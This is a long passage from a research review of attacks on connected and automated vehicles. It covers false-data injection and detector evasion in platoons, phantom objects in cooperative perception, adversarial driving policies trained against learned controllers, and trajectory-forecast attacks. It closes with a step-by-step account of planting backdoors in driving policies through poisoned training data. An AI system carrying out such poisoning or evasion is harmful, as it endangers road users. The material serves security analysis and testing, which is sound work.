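A more careful attacker makes the false values consistent with each other. In *Attack Impact and Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Platoons* (2022), Kalogiannis, Khodaei and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm simulated four controllers under this kind of attack. The attacker shifts its reported position a little in each message, then adjusts the reported speed and acceleration to match.

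The attack was much more effective against three of the four controllers when the false values were consistent with each other. When the attacker falsified only its position, by a fixed amount, the consensus controller led to a crash in every simulation and the other three never did. When the reported speed and acceleration matched the false position, those three led to a crash in every simulation and the consensus controller did in half. The loss-tolerant controller ignores reported position, but it uses reported acceleration, which was also false in the second case.

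A malicious leader can do more harm than a malicious follower, because several controllers send the leader's data to every vehicle. When the leader of a steadily moving platoon sent consistent false data, most collisions occurred at speed differences of 50 to 65 km/h. Van der Heijden and colleagues left out attacks by the leader because whoever controls the leader already controls the platoon.

An insider may be able to become a leader by exploiting how some platooning protocols handle vehicles that join or leave in the middle. These protocols temporarily split the platoon, and the vehicle just behind the split leads the rear part. An insider could have an accomplice ask to join directly in front of it and so gain control of every vehicle behind it. A protocol by Kalogiannis and colleagues removes this opportunity by keeping the platoon whole under its original leader while the vehicles open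 a gap.

### What an attacker needs to stay unnoticed

An attacker may want to redirect a platoon rather than crash it. Eslami and Pirani (2025), in *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons*, study an attacker who alters messages on their way between vehicles so that followers obey a phantom leader. Each follower $i$ runs a simple check by calculating

$$r_i = \sum_j \lVert x_i - \tilde{x}_j + d_{ij} \rVert$$

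where $x_i$ is its own position, speed and acceleration, $\tilde{x}_j$ is the state it receives from neighbour $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the intended spacing between them. If everyone is in formation, $r_i$ is zero.

The check is weak because the follower also steers by the received values. If these values all describe the same phantom leader, the follower moves into formation with the phantom, and $r_i$ returns to zero. The attack is stealthy in the sense that the check eventually shows nothing wrong.

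An attacker's requirements depend on which vehicles communicate with each other. Eslami and Pirani consider a platoon in which the leader sends messages only to the nearest few followers, and each follower exchanges messages with its nearest neighbours.

| Leader's messages | Vehicles redirected | Links the attacker must alter | Motion the attacker must observe | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
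| Open to attack | All followers | Every link from the leader | The leader's | Which links come from the leader |
| Secure | All followers without a direct link to the leader | Every link into and out of that group | The leader's | Those links and the order of the vehicles |
| Secure | Some of the followers without a direct link | Every link into and out of the chosen vehicles | The leader's, and that of any vehicle the attack cuts off from the leader | The whole communication network |

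Although none of these attacks requires a model of how the vehicles accelerate or brake, the controller can still limit the attacker. With one design that uses fixed settings, the phantom escapes the check only if it manoeuvres no more sharply than the designers expected of the real leader. A sharper phantom can still draw the followers away, but the check reveals it.

Securing the leader's messages protects the vehicles that receive them directly, because their check detects any departure from the leader's motion. In a simulation with four followers, the real leader drove at about 20 m/s and the phantom at about 10 m/s. All four followers slowed down to follow the phantom when the leader's links were unsecured. When those links were secured, the two followers that received the leader's messages directly stayed with it, and the other two followed the phantom. More direct links to the leader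 would leave fewer vehicles exposed, but they would not help if the leader itself were an insider.

The result depends heavily on how basic the check is. It compares radio data only with the vehicle's own state and ignores the radar. In the simulation with open links, the first follower's radar would have shown the real leader pulling away at 10 m/s. The check also raises false alarms whenever the platoon is settling into formation. When the leader's links are secure, the vehicles next to the redirected group can detect an attack that starts during steady driving, but they cannot distinguish an attack that starts while the platoon is settling from a false alarm.

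### Objects that only another vehicle can see

In cooperative perception, vehicles also share what their sensors detect. For example, a car with a view around a corner sends the positions and speeds of the vehicles and pedestrians there to a car without one. An attacker can report an object that does not exist, omit a real one, or misreport its position. A phantom car may cause needless braking, while an omitted one may lead a driver or automated system to enter a junction that is not clear.

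A false report about a place the receiving car cannot sense is harder to check than a false report about the sender. A follower can compare its neighbour's claimed position with its own radar, but a car at a blind junction relies on shared data because its own sensors cannot see the area. It therefore needs another source to confirm the report.

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulated systems that trace a false report through to a vehicle's reaction. MISO-V uses neighbouring vehicles' observations to detect a phantom car at a T-junction, and rejecting the phantom changes the tested vehicle's decision. Zhang and colleagues examined six attacks that falsify the position or speed of shared objects in a system that can make a car brake at an intersection.

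Checking a report against those of other vehicles works only if the vehicles are independent. A Sybil attacker, who poses as several vehicles at once, could report a phantom object and also invent the vehicles that confirm it. On a quiet road, there may be no honest vehicle with a view of the same spot. Limiting how many certificates a car can use at once is therefore as important to this defense as the method for combining reports.

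### Collusion at traffic lights

A traffic signal that relies on reports from approaching vehicles has a similar weakness. Suppose a learned policy sets the lights to reduce waiting, using the positions and speeds that vehicles report. Cars on a side road could report that they are queuing when they are still some distance away. The policy would then overestimate the queue and might give them an early green light, making traffic on the main road wait longer.

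One car adds only one vehicle to a traffic signal's count, so it may not change the signal's decision. A group that coordinates its reports could change it more often. Members would gain less as the group grew, because those on crossing roads would compete for green lights. Unlike an attacker who wants a crash, these drivers want a shorter trip, so they have a reason to keep their reports believable and to repeat the deception every day.

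A camera or a detector under the road can expose cars that falsely claim to be waiting at the stop line, but it is less useful for cars farther back, outside its range. A traffic signal could give unconfirmed reports less weight, but it would then lose some of the advance warning from radio.

### Checking reports against motion

The simplest defence is to reject impossible values, such as an acceleration no car can reach or a position that jumps between messages. A receiver can also compare a report with its own sensors. Van der Heijden and colleagues summarise a method by DeBruhl and colleagues in which each vehicle predicts how the vehicle ahead should move and switches to adaptive cruise control (ACC) if that vehicle's behaviour seems to differ from its reports. Researchers call these checks misbehaviour detection.

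Much of this research uses VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated V2V messages labeled to show which are false. According to Gaber and colleagues, the original version covers five ways of falsifying a position, and the later VeReMi NextGen covers 15 attacks in cities and on highways, with several types of driver. Kalogiannis and colleagues cite results from an extended version of VeReMi in which plausibility and consistency checks were about 85% accurate on false positions but only about 40% accurate on false speeds.

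Learned detectors do better when the data are complete. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) trained a detector by reinforcement learning, penalizing it more for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored at least 0.97 on false positions and speeds, but only 0.82 on messages with correct contents that the sender had deliberately delayed.

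Real data have gaps because buildings block signals and sensors fail. With 20% of values missing at random, the detector's score for one type of false position fell from 0.98 to 0.58. An attacker who filled the gaps with statistically ordinary-looking values evaded the learned detector in 58% to 78% of attempts. A conventional detector built from decision trees missed at most 35% of these attempts, and less than 1% for one pattern of missing data, although the learned detector had usually performed better when no attacker exploited the gaps. Sedar and Kalalas ran this evasion test on only one type of attack, random false speeds.

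Attacks are also harder to distinguish from normal driving when a vehicle joins or leaves a platoon, because the vehicles behave unusually. Kalogiannis and colleagues tested an existing detector that uses a Kalman filter to predict each measurement from earlier ones and flags measurements that differ greatly from the prediction. The detector worked while the platoon kept its formation, but it flagged every ordinary join and exit as an attack.

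Their own detector learns what the gap and relative speed normally look like during steady driving, joining and leaving, then compares the last second of driving with each pattern. It reached an F1 score of about 87%. On a real road, nearly all messages would be accurate, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than this score suggests. For example, if one message in 1,000 is false and a detector wrongly flags 1% of accurate messages, it raises about ten false alarms for every false message it catches.

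A filter's false alarms can also be dangerous. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) notes that if a filter meant to block forged emergency-braking messages drops a genuine one, it replaces one safety failure with another.

Recorded datasets also cannot show how a missed attack affects traffic, because the vehicles in them never react to the false messages. Gaber and colleagues built a simulation in which vehicles do react. It contains 76 attacks in nine groups, and in one test, one in five of the 1,870 vehicles was an attacker. Every group of attacks led to at least one request for a vehicle to change speed. However, the researchers had switched off message signing, and vehicles skipped the simulator's usual check for a safe following speed while carrying out these requests. Collision counts from this set-up would therefore be a poor guide to collisions on real roads.

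### Correcting the message or limiting its effect

A receiver can try to work out what an attacker added to a false message instead of discarding it. In *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (Eslami and Yu, 2026), each vehicle sends a second signal that it calculates from its own motion.

Suppose the sender's true value is $x$ and the second signal settles at $gx$, where $g$ switches between two values on a schedule known to the sender and the receiver. An attacker adds $a$ to the first signal and $b$ to the second. The receiver multiplies the first by $g$ and subtracts the result from the second:

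$$(gx + b) - g(x + a) = b - ga$$

The attacker can hide the change by choosing $b = ga$. But when $g$ switches to $g'$, the difference becomes $(g - g')a$, which is zero only if $a = 0$. The receiver can then estimate $a$ and subtract it from the message.

The estimate takes time to settle, so its error depends on how quickly the false signal changes rather than on its size. A large false signal that changes slowly is therefore easier to correct than a small one that changes quickly.

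Eslami and Yu simulated a leader and seven followers with normal gaps of 29 metres, and attacked all seven links at once. Without their correction method, the smallest gap fell to 3.6 metres in one attack and 13.3 metres in another. With it, the smallest gap was 25.9 metres in both. Unlike many other methods, theirs does not need a majority of honest neighbours. However, the simulated vehicles kept a time gap of 1.2 seconds, much longer than the gaps that make cooperative adaptive cruise control attractive.

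The method assumes that the sender is honest and that someone changes its messages in transit. An insider could calculate both signals from the same false motion. The two would then agree under either value of $g$, so the receiver would probably find nothing to correct.

*Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* describes a defence that works even if nobody detects the attack. A sensor-based adaptive cruise controller issues the basic driving commands, and radio data can adjust them only within limits. The limits tighten as the vehicle approaches a state from which it could no longer avoid a collision.

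In simulations, eleven vehicles drove at 90 km/h with 6-metre gaps. All of them received false acceleration data, and the leader made an emergency stop at the end. With detection switched off, there were no collisions in 1,000 runs of each of three types of attack. The method by Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues described earlier prevented collisions during the attack but failed in every run when the leader braked hard. It limits only the radio-based part of the command, while an emergency stop uses up the braking power that the radio and sensor parts share.

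The guarantee against collisions depends on accurate sensor readings and on brakes that respond as the model assumes. In a test, four small robot cars also avoided a collision when the leader sent false acceleration data and detection was off. The false data could still make the gaps between the cars shrink and grow, so the platoon drove poorly.

### Falling back to ordinary cruise control

A vehicle that detects unreliable messages can ignore them and switch to adaptive cruise control (ACC), but it then needs a longer gap. At 90 km/h, moving from a 5-metre gap to a two-second gap adds 45 metres. A car driving 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) slower than the vehicle ahead needs about 23 seconds to fall that far back. If all five followers in a platoon of six do this at the same time, the last one has to drop back 225 metres relative to the leader. To finish in the same 23 seconds, it would have to drive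 about 36 km/h slower than the leader.

The vehicle is vulnerable until the gap is long enough, so early detection matters. In one simulation by Kalogiannis and colleagues, switching to ACC prevented a crash when a single insider sent false accelerations. When an accomplice also jammed another vehicle, the detector still noticed the attack, but the vehicles crashed. The researchers attribute this to the detector's processing delay of 1.5 to 3.9 seconds. A car closing in at 2 m/s covers 3 to 8 metres in that time, and the gaps in this simulation were 5 metres.

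A loss-tolerant controller can bridge part of the delay by estimating the missing acceleration. The estimate gets worse the longer the jamming lasts, so van der Heijden and colleagues recommend using this controller first, then switching to full ACC. They add that the whole platoon should agree on the switch so that its vehicles don't run different controllers.

Fallback also lets an attacker do a lesser harm. Anyone who can jam the radio or send obviously false messages can make the platoon give up its short gaps and lose the savings in fuel and road space.

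### When the report is true

Consistency checks compare what a vehicle reports with how it moves, so they miss the hostile manoeuvres described in the previous section if the attacker reports them accurately. Methods that estimate injected signals will probably miss them too, because the attacker hasn't injected any.

Limits on the radio-based command can still prevent a collision, whether the message is true or false, as long as the underlying ACC can handle the braking. They do not prevent the slowdown. A detector that learns normal driving patterns, like the one from KTH, might flag the movement itself as unusual. It would then have to distinguish a hostile stop from an emergency stop, and the two can look identical from behind.

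A false message can also affect other vehicles indirectly, through accurate messages. In one sequence that Gaber and colleagues recorded, a vehicle changed its speed in response to an attacker's message and accurately broadcast its new motion, and another vehicle reacted to that broadcast. A check on the broadcast would have found nothing wrong because it contained no false data.

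## Can ordinary-looking driving mislead a learned driving policy?

Attackers who make a platoon oscillate can plan their movements in advance because they know the formula the other vehicles follow. A learned policy has no short formula to analyse because its behaviour comes from the many numbers inside a neural network. An attacker therefore has to find its weak points by trial and error, which reinforcement learning can automate. The result is an adversarial policy, which is trained to make another agent fail by acting in the same world, without tampering with that agent's inputs or software.

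The attackers in this section only drive. Nobody has tampered with the victim's training, so there is no backdoor to set off.

### A robot that wins by lying down

The idea comes from research on simulated sports. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied a game in which one humanoid robot runs for a finish line while another tries to block it. The runner had already practised against old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million steps. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

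The new blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up. The runner lost 86% of games against it, compared with 47% against a normal blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed value. The blinded runner beat the same adversarial blocker in 99% of games. The blocker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, and hardly at all by getting in its way. However, blinding made the runner weaker against a normal blocker, which beat it in 78% of games.

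A blocker that moved at random and one that did not move each won less than 1% of games. To disrupt the runner, the attacker needed the particular behaviour that training had found, not just strange behaviour.

The method worked better against some victims than others. In a sumo game, where a robot loses by falling over, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to observe, were also harder to mislead than humanoids.

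All these games are zero-sum, where the best strategy guarantees a minimum expected score against any opponent. Driving has no such guarantee, and Gleave and colleagues warn that in collaborative games like driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable. A car that enters a junction on a green light relies on the cross traffic to stop, and a policy that relied on nobody would never enter the junction. A successful attack in traffic therefore does not prove that the victim's policy was badly designed.

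### Training an attacker in traffic

Studies of driving mostly follow the same recipe, with an extra step to keep the attacker's driving believable:

1. Train the victim in ordinary simulated traffic, then stop it from learning.
2. Reward the attacker when the victim fails.
3. Limit how the attacker may move, or penalise it for causing a crash itself.

Freezing the victim turns a contest between two learners into an ordinary training problem for one. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the probability that traffic moves from situation $s$ to $s'$ when the attacker does $a$ and the victim does $b$, and let $\pi(b \mid s)$ be the victim's fixed policy. From the attacker's side, the world then behaves as

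$$T_{\text{att}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The victim is now effectively part of the attacker's environment, and its behavior is predictable on average. The attacker only needs to try actions many times and observe the results, without knowing $\pi$ or $T$.

Limits on an attacker's movement matter more in driving than in wrestling, because the easiest way to make a car fail is to ram it. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) addresses this through the attacker's reward. On a simulated highway, an attacker earned 1 point if only the victim crashed and half a point if both crashed, but lost 1 point if only the attacker crashed. The half point still gives the attacker a reason to ram the victim. The victim's score fell when these attackers surrounded it, but the paper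 gives few figures beyond its training curves.

### Crashes that are the victim's fault

A stricter approach is to reward the attacker only when the victim is to blame. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of blame from responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules that expresses the legal duty of care mathematically. The rules include not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

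Their victim was a learned policy for changing lanes on a three-lane highway, with an added safety check that could overrule a dangerous choice. The attacker earned most when the victim caused a crash without attempting the expected evasive action, such as braking hard. It earned less if the victim had at least tried, and it lost points if another car was at fault. Each version of the test ran for a million episodes of up to 200 steps. Leaving out crashes for which another car was responsible, the results were:

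| Cars on the road | At-fault crashes per million episodes, no attacker | With one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,172 |
| 15 | 69 | 755 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 |

With ten cars on the road, one attacker made at-fault crashes 23 times as common. The victim failed to attempt the right evasive action in 821 of the 1,172 at-fault crashes with an attacker, but had attempted it before every at-fault crash without one.

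The absolute risk stayed low. The attacker succeeded in about one episode in 850, which is one at-fault crash roughly every 47 hours of driving if a step lasts one second, as it did in training. This attacker would be nearly useless for causing a particular crash on a particular day. A fleet operator would still be alarmed, because without an attacker the rate was one crash in about 1,100 hours.

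The victim was not always clearly to blame in the crashes counted as its fault. Zhang, Peng and colleagues assign blame from the situation one step before impact, so if the attacker cuts in sharply and brakes a few seconds later, the victim may be blamed because it is by then the rear car. The largest group of crashes, 504 of the 1,172, happened when the victim and another car moved into the middle lane from opposite sides. The researchers describe this as shared responsibility, with the car from the left mainly to blame under Chinese law. The attacker also did not always keep to the rules, since with ten cars there were another 657 crashes in which the other car was responsible.

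### An odd car at a junction

The policies above receive lists of positions and speeds. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) tested learned victim policies that drive from camera images in CARLA, a more detailed simulator. Their method, MAD-ARL, places two victim cars and one attacker at a T-junction. The victims try to go straight across while the attacker turns left.

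The researchers rewarded one attacker for collisions and for leaving the road, and another only for leaving the road. The second did far more harm. With it, the two victims' average rates of collision with other cars (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0 to 0.55 and 0.40, compared with 0.19 and 0.10 with the first. The victims also left their lanes much more often, and some of their collisions were with each other. The attacker disrupted both victims' driving, although it had trained against only one of them.

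This resembles the robot on the ground, since an attacker that was not trying to hit anyone caused the most crashes. But Sharif and Marijan compared their attackers with a baseline that had no attacker, and did not report a test with a car that drove at random. Gleave and colleagues needed that kind of test to rule out the possibility that their victims failed merely because the opponent's behavior was unfamiliar. Sharif and Marijan's victims had trained for only 610 episodes and drove imperfectly even when left alone, with off-road error rates of 0.09 and 0.28, so any third car behaving oddly might have confused them. It is also hard to call a car ordinary-looking when it leaves the road at a junction.

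### Misleading the forecast

Many automated cars use one component to forecast where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds and another to plan a path around them, rather than a single network that goes from observation to action. An attacker can target the forecast.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, started with recorded drives and shifted one car's path slightly, by no more than a metre at any point. That is small enough for a car in the middle of its lane to stay in it. They also limited speed and acceleration to the range found in nearly all the recorded data. Within those bounds, they searched for the path that would make the forecast most wrong. For an attack that aims to make the car appear to drift left, for example, the search maximises

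$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} (p_t - s_t)\cdot r_t$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$, $s_t$ is the true one, $r_t$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing left, and $L$ is the number of steps forecast.

The attack raised the average forecasting error by 167% across ten combinations of models and datasets. In 62% of attacks, the forecast shifted by more than half a lane, about the point where the researchers expect a car to change its plans. In one case, a car alongside the victim drove straight ahead but was forecast to change lanes. The victim's planner called for a deceleration of 12 m/s², more than most cars can manage on a dry road. The researchers reproduced the attack in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. If the victim were leading a platoon, its followers would have to brake as well.

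The deception is hard to sustain. On one dataset, 54% of attacks on a single forecast shifted it by more than half a lane, but only 22% did when the attacker had to mislead every forecast for three seconds. The planner constantly updates its plan, so a brief error may pass before the car responds much to it.

The attack also depends on what counts as a drivable path. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, point out that the recorded data contain accelerations above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. These values come from estimating acceleration from positions recorded only twice a second, so limits based on them allow impossible manoeuvres. Cao and colleagues repeated the earlier attack with realistic limits, then tried a better search. Their search adjusts the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions, with a simple model of vehicle motion to keep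 the path drivable. They tested four versions of two forecasting models:

| Attack | Rise in average forecast error | Physically impossible paths |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier search, original limits | 21–35% | 9–14% |
| Earlier search, realistic limits | 0–3% | 0% |
| AdvDO | 70–85% | 0% |

Realistic limits removed almost all of the earlier attack's effect, but the better search more than restored it. The effect still depends on how much freedom the attacker has. The error rose by only 15–32% when the attacker's car had to finish its altered path in the same state as in the original recording.

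Cao and colleagues then connected the forecasts to two planners and attacked them in 150 recorded scenes. When the planners followed a single six-second plan, the attacks led to collisions in 26 scenes with one planner and 10 with the other. When they replanned every half second, as a real car would, the numbers fell to 12 and 7. The second planner also left the road in 23 scenes, even with replanning. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not brake or swerve to avoid a car that had stopped unexpectedly, so some of these collisions might not happen among drivers who react.

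The attackers in these experiments usually had full access to the forecasting model, but full access may not be necessary. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues let the attacker see only the model's outputs, the attack worked about as well. Paths designed for one model also raised another model's error in 90% of cases, though usually by much less.

### Attackers who take no part in the task

The attackers so far stay close to their victim and interact with it directly. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether bystanders could do the same harm. Their "neutral" agents neither help nor compete in the victims' task, and can affect the victims only through their shared environment. On a highway, such an agent would be a car that happens to be travelling the same way as a group of cooperating vehicles. The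 researchers suggest that a company might use such cars to make a rival's vehicles crash.

A bystander has trouble measuring its own success. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can simply take the victim's score and reverse its sign, but a stranger on the road does not know what a car's designers rewarded. Peng and colleagues therefore start from ways in which the task can visibly fail, which they call failure paths. For driving, they list a collision, not arriving in time, and breaking a traffic rule by driving against the flow. The attacker's reward is a weighted sum

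$$R = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + \dots + w_n R_n$$

where $R_j$ measures progress towards failure $j$ and the attacker chooses the weights $w_j$.

The attacker still needs a reward at each step, even though it can observe only part of the traffic. Peng and colleagues assume that it learns only at the end of an episode whether the victims succeeded. The final reward is zero if they succeeded and large if they failed. It is hard to tell from this single reward which of the many earlier movements helped.

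To fill the gap, they train a second neural network to estimate the reward step by step. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type that carries information forward from earlier inputs, so it can make some use of a car that has since passed out of view. At each step $t$, it takes the attackers' partial observation $o_t$ and gives an estimate $M(o_t)$. Training adjusts it to reduce

$$\left(R_{\text{final}} - \sum_{t=1}^{l} M(o_t)\right)^2$$

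where $l$ is the length of the episode. In other words, the estimates have to add up to the known outcome.

The total for any one episode can be divided among its steps in countless ways. Over many episodes, though, situations that often come before a failure should get higher estimates, because only then can the sums match the totals across all episodes. The attackers then train together on these estimates as if they were real rewards, using QMIX, a standard method that combines each attacker's expected reward into one total for the group.

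Peng and colleagues tested the method in Highway-env, a simple driving simulator, and in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a game benchmark for learned agents that cooperate. All the victims had frozen policies.

| Scenario | Victims | Attackers | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 3 | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 1 | 3 | 72% | 28% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers a side | 8 | Not listed with the result | 95% | 8% |

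The researchers summarise the driving results as reductions of 80% and 40%, but their detailed figures show slightly larger falls for the victims, of 88 and 44 percentage points.

On the highway, attackers using the estimated reward reduced the victims' success by about 90%, compared with 25% using a conventional reward from earlier work. At the intersection, the reductions were 45% and 30%. More attackers generally did more damage in the game, though Peng and colleagues note that a larger group is also easier to detect. They also tried several countermeasures, with mixed results.

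### What the bystander result does and does not establish

The fall from 100% to 12% in the experiment supports a narrower claim than that strangers could reliably crash a group of automated cars by driving past.

Failure includes being late, and the published success rates do not separate crashes from delays. Three cars driving slowly side by side could delay any driver, including an expert human. Gleave and colleagues could tell obstruction from deception by blinding the victim, but Peng and colleagues report no similar test. So it is unclear whether the bystanders misled the victims' policies or mostly got in their way.

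The share of attackers was also unusually high. In each driving scenario, three of the five vehicles around the victims were working together against them, whereas a real group of attackers would be a few cars among dozens. At the intersection, the victim failed 28% of the time even with no attack, which is far too often for a public road.

Highway-env leaves out realistic physics and sensors so that researchers can study decisions in isolation. Its background drivers behave in simplified ways, and the victims' policies are small research models. These simplifications could cause the results to overstate or understate the risk to commercial systems. A commercial system has more training, and it has emergency braking and other safeguards that do not depend on the learned policy. But it also takes in far more information, and in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, victims with more to observe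 were easier to mislead.

The practical obstacle may be the amount of training an attack requires. On one StarCraft map, the attackers needed two million episodes to train. If each episode were a one-minute encounter on a real road, training would take almost four years of continuous driving, and the victim's owner would probably notice the crashes. A realistic attacker would have to train in a simulator against a copy of the victim, or against a similar policy in the hope that the attack transfers. Peng and colleagues leave transfer to future work.

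There is a reasonable argument for assuming that the victim's driving policy stays fixed while an attack is developed. Retraining and re-evaluating a policy takes a long time, so a manufacturer cannot respond to every new attack immediately. However, an unrelated software update could stop an attack that took months to develop from working.

The wider literature has the same gap. In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) surveyed 86 studies and found that most attacks on learned driving had never involved a real car. Only a minority assumed that the attacker lacked inside knowledge of the system. Few considered sensor noise, delays or weather, any of which might disrupt a carefully chosen path. Researchers have also begun to study cooperative driving. Demontis and colleagues describe simulations by Alzubaidi and colleagues in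 which an attacking agent among cooperating vehicles causes collisions in one version and lowers average speed in the other.

### The same method as a safety test

Most of these researchers (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, Sharif and Marijan, and Srinivasan and colleagues) present their adversaries as a way to find faults before a car reaches the road.

A trained attacker helps testers find crashes faster. In the lane-changing study, ordinary traffic with ten cars produced about one at-fault crash every 20,000 episodes, while the trained attacker produced one about every 850. Testers can then replay each crash to look for its cause. In one crash, the victim had to either hit the car in front or be hit from behind, and it hit the car in front. The researchers trace this to a correctable design fault, a reward that treated all collisions as equally bad.

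A developer also has an advantage over an attacker because the developer owns the policy and can run it against adversaries millions of times without hurting anyone. The attacker first has to obtain a copy or build a substitute.

However, failing to find an attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better search might find one. With realistic limits, the earlier attack on forecasting models raised their error by at most 3%, but AdvDO raised the error of the same models by at least 70%.

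### An attack or just difficult traffic?

A crash in one of these tests does not always reveal a flaw. If a car cuts in a metre ahead and stops suddenly, no policy could avoid a collision, and the developer learns nothing useful. The test is more informative if a competent driver, or the same policy with a small change, would have handled the same situation. The example of the robot on the ground easily meets this condition, since the runner only had to ignore the robot.

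Deciding who was to blame for a failure is useful only if the tester considers the whole manoeuvre, not just the last second. The tester can also compare a trained attacker with random or aggressive drivers. If those drivers cause the failure as often as the attacker does, the policy has a general problem with difficult traffic. A failure that only the attacker causes points to a specific weakness that ordinary testing would probably miss.

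None of this helps the car at the time, because a hostile manoeuvre can look just like an innocent one. Intent may become apparent only if the same rare manoeuvre keeps happening near the same company's vehicles.

Drivers can sometimes exploit a policy without causing it to misinterpret the situation. For example, a driver who knows that a robotaxi will always give way can push in front of it every time. The developer could make the robotaxi yield less often, but it would then also yield less often to drivers who had simply misjudged a gap.

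## Can a nearby car's manoeuvre set off a hidden backdoor?

The attackers in the previous section had to find a weakness that a driving policy already had. Someone who can influence the policy's training can instead plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness with a trigger they choose. The trigger can be a manoeuvre that any driver could perform. The attacker or someone else can then set off the backdoor, perhaps months later, by performing that manoeuvre near the car.

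### How a backdoor gets into a policy

A neural network learns whatever patterns reliably link its training examples to the right answer. An attacker can exploit this by adding examples in which the trigger always goes with a harmful action:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a particular manoeuvre by a neighbouring car, and a harmful response, such as accelerating.
2. The attacker adds driving records in which the trigger appears and the harmful response counts as correct. In reinforcement learning, that means giving the response a high reward.
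3. The policy trains on these records together with the honest ones, so it learns to drive normally and also learns the harmful response.
4. The finished policy passes the developer's tests, as long as none of them happens to contain the trigger.

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, express the attacker's aim as two conditions. Let $M(x)$ be the clean policy's action when it observes $x$, $M'(x)$ the backdoored policy's action, and $y(x)$ the action the attacker wants. Then

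$$P\big(|M'(x) - y(x)| > \varepsilon\big) < \delta \quad \text{when } x \text{ is a trigger}$$

$$P\big(|M'(x) - M(x)| > \varepsilon\big) < \delta \quad \text{when it is not}$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that can differ between the two lines. The first condition makes the attack reliable, and the second keeps it hidden.

Researchers make different assumptions about how much access the attacker would have. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker obtains the genuine training data, retrains a finished controller and supplies the altered version to the user. Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, assume that a developer outsources the training, so the attacker can change the data, the rewards and the training process. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, suggest that a dishonest labelling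 contractor could plant the backdoor. Developers of automated cars routinely pay outside companies to label their recordings, and the makers of two well-known public driving datasets credit the same contractor.

Data labelling may give an attacker less opportunity to plant the backdoor than it seems to. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the poisoned records contain extra vehicles, false actions by the victim's car and false rewards. A contractor who only marks the objects in a recorded scene would not normally supply any of these.

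### A trigger made of true measurements

Most earlier backdoor research used images, with triggers such as a sticker on a road sign or sunglasses on a face. Chen and colleagues point out that such triggers are awkward to use against a car. The attacker usually cannot edit the camera's output, so they have to put a physical object in view, and the policy may not recognise it from another angle or in different light. Someone may also find and remove the sticker.

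When the trigger is a manoeuvre, the victim's radar measures the attacker's real speed and distance, so checks for false data find nothing to remove, as with the truthful reports described earlier. Better sensors would only measure the trigger more accurately. They would not fix the fault, which is in how the policy has learned to respond to true data.

However, physics limits this kind of trigger much more than it limits a sticker. A car cannot jump sideways or change speed instantly, and a driver cannot hold an exact speed and distance while the surrounding traffic keeps changing. The trigger therefore has to cover a range of similar situations. A wider range is easier for the attacker to hit, but ordinary traffic is also more likely to set off the trigger by accident.

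### A traffic-smoothing car that causes jams

Wang and colleagues attacked a controller designed to prevent traffic jams. In an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, drivers tried to circle a track at the same constant speed, and stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing blocked the road. Stern and colleagues later showed on a real track that one automated car can remove such waves.

Wang and colleagues reproduced this in simulation, with 21 vehicles on a 230-metre ring road. Their clean controller, trained by reinforcement learning, observed only the motion of its own car and the car ahead. It removed the waves in about 50 seconds, and all the vehicles then moved steadily at about 14 km/h.

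The researchers then retrained the controller with 800 poisoned samples mixed into 80,000 genuine ones. In one version, the trigger made the automated car brake hard while another car was close behind, then speed up again. Human drivers react late and brake harder to compensate, so the disturbance grew. Stop-and-go waves returned within about 25 seconds, and some vehicles stopped. In the same situation, the clean controller accelerated slightly and caused no jam.

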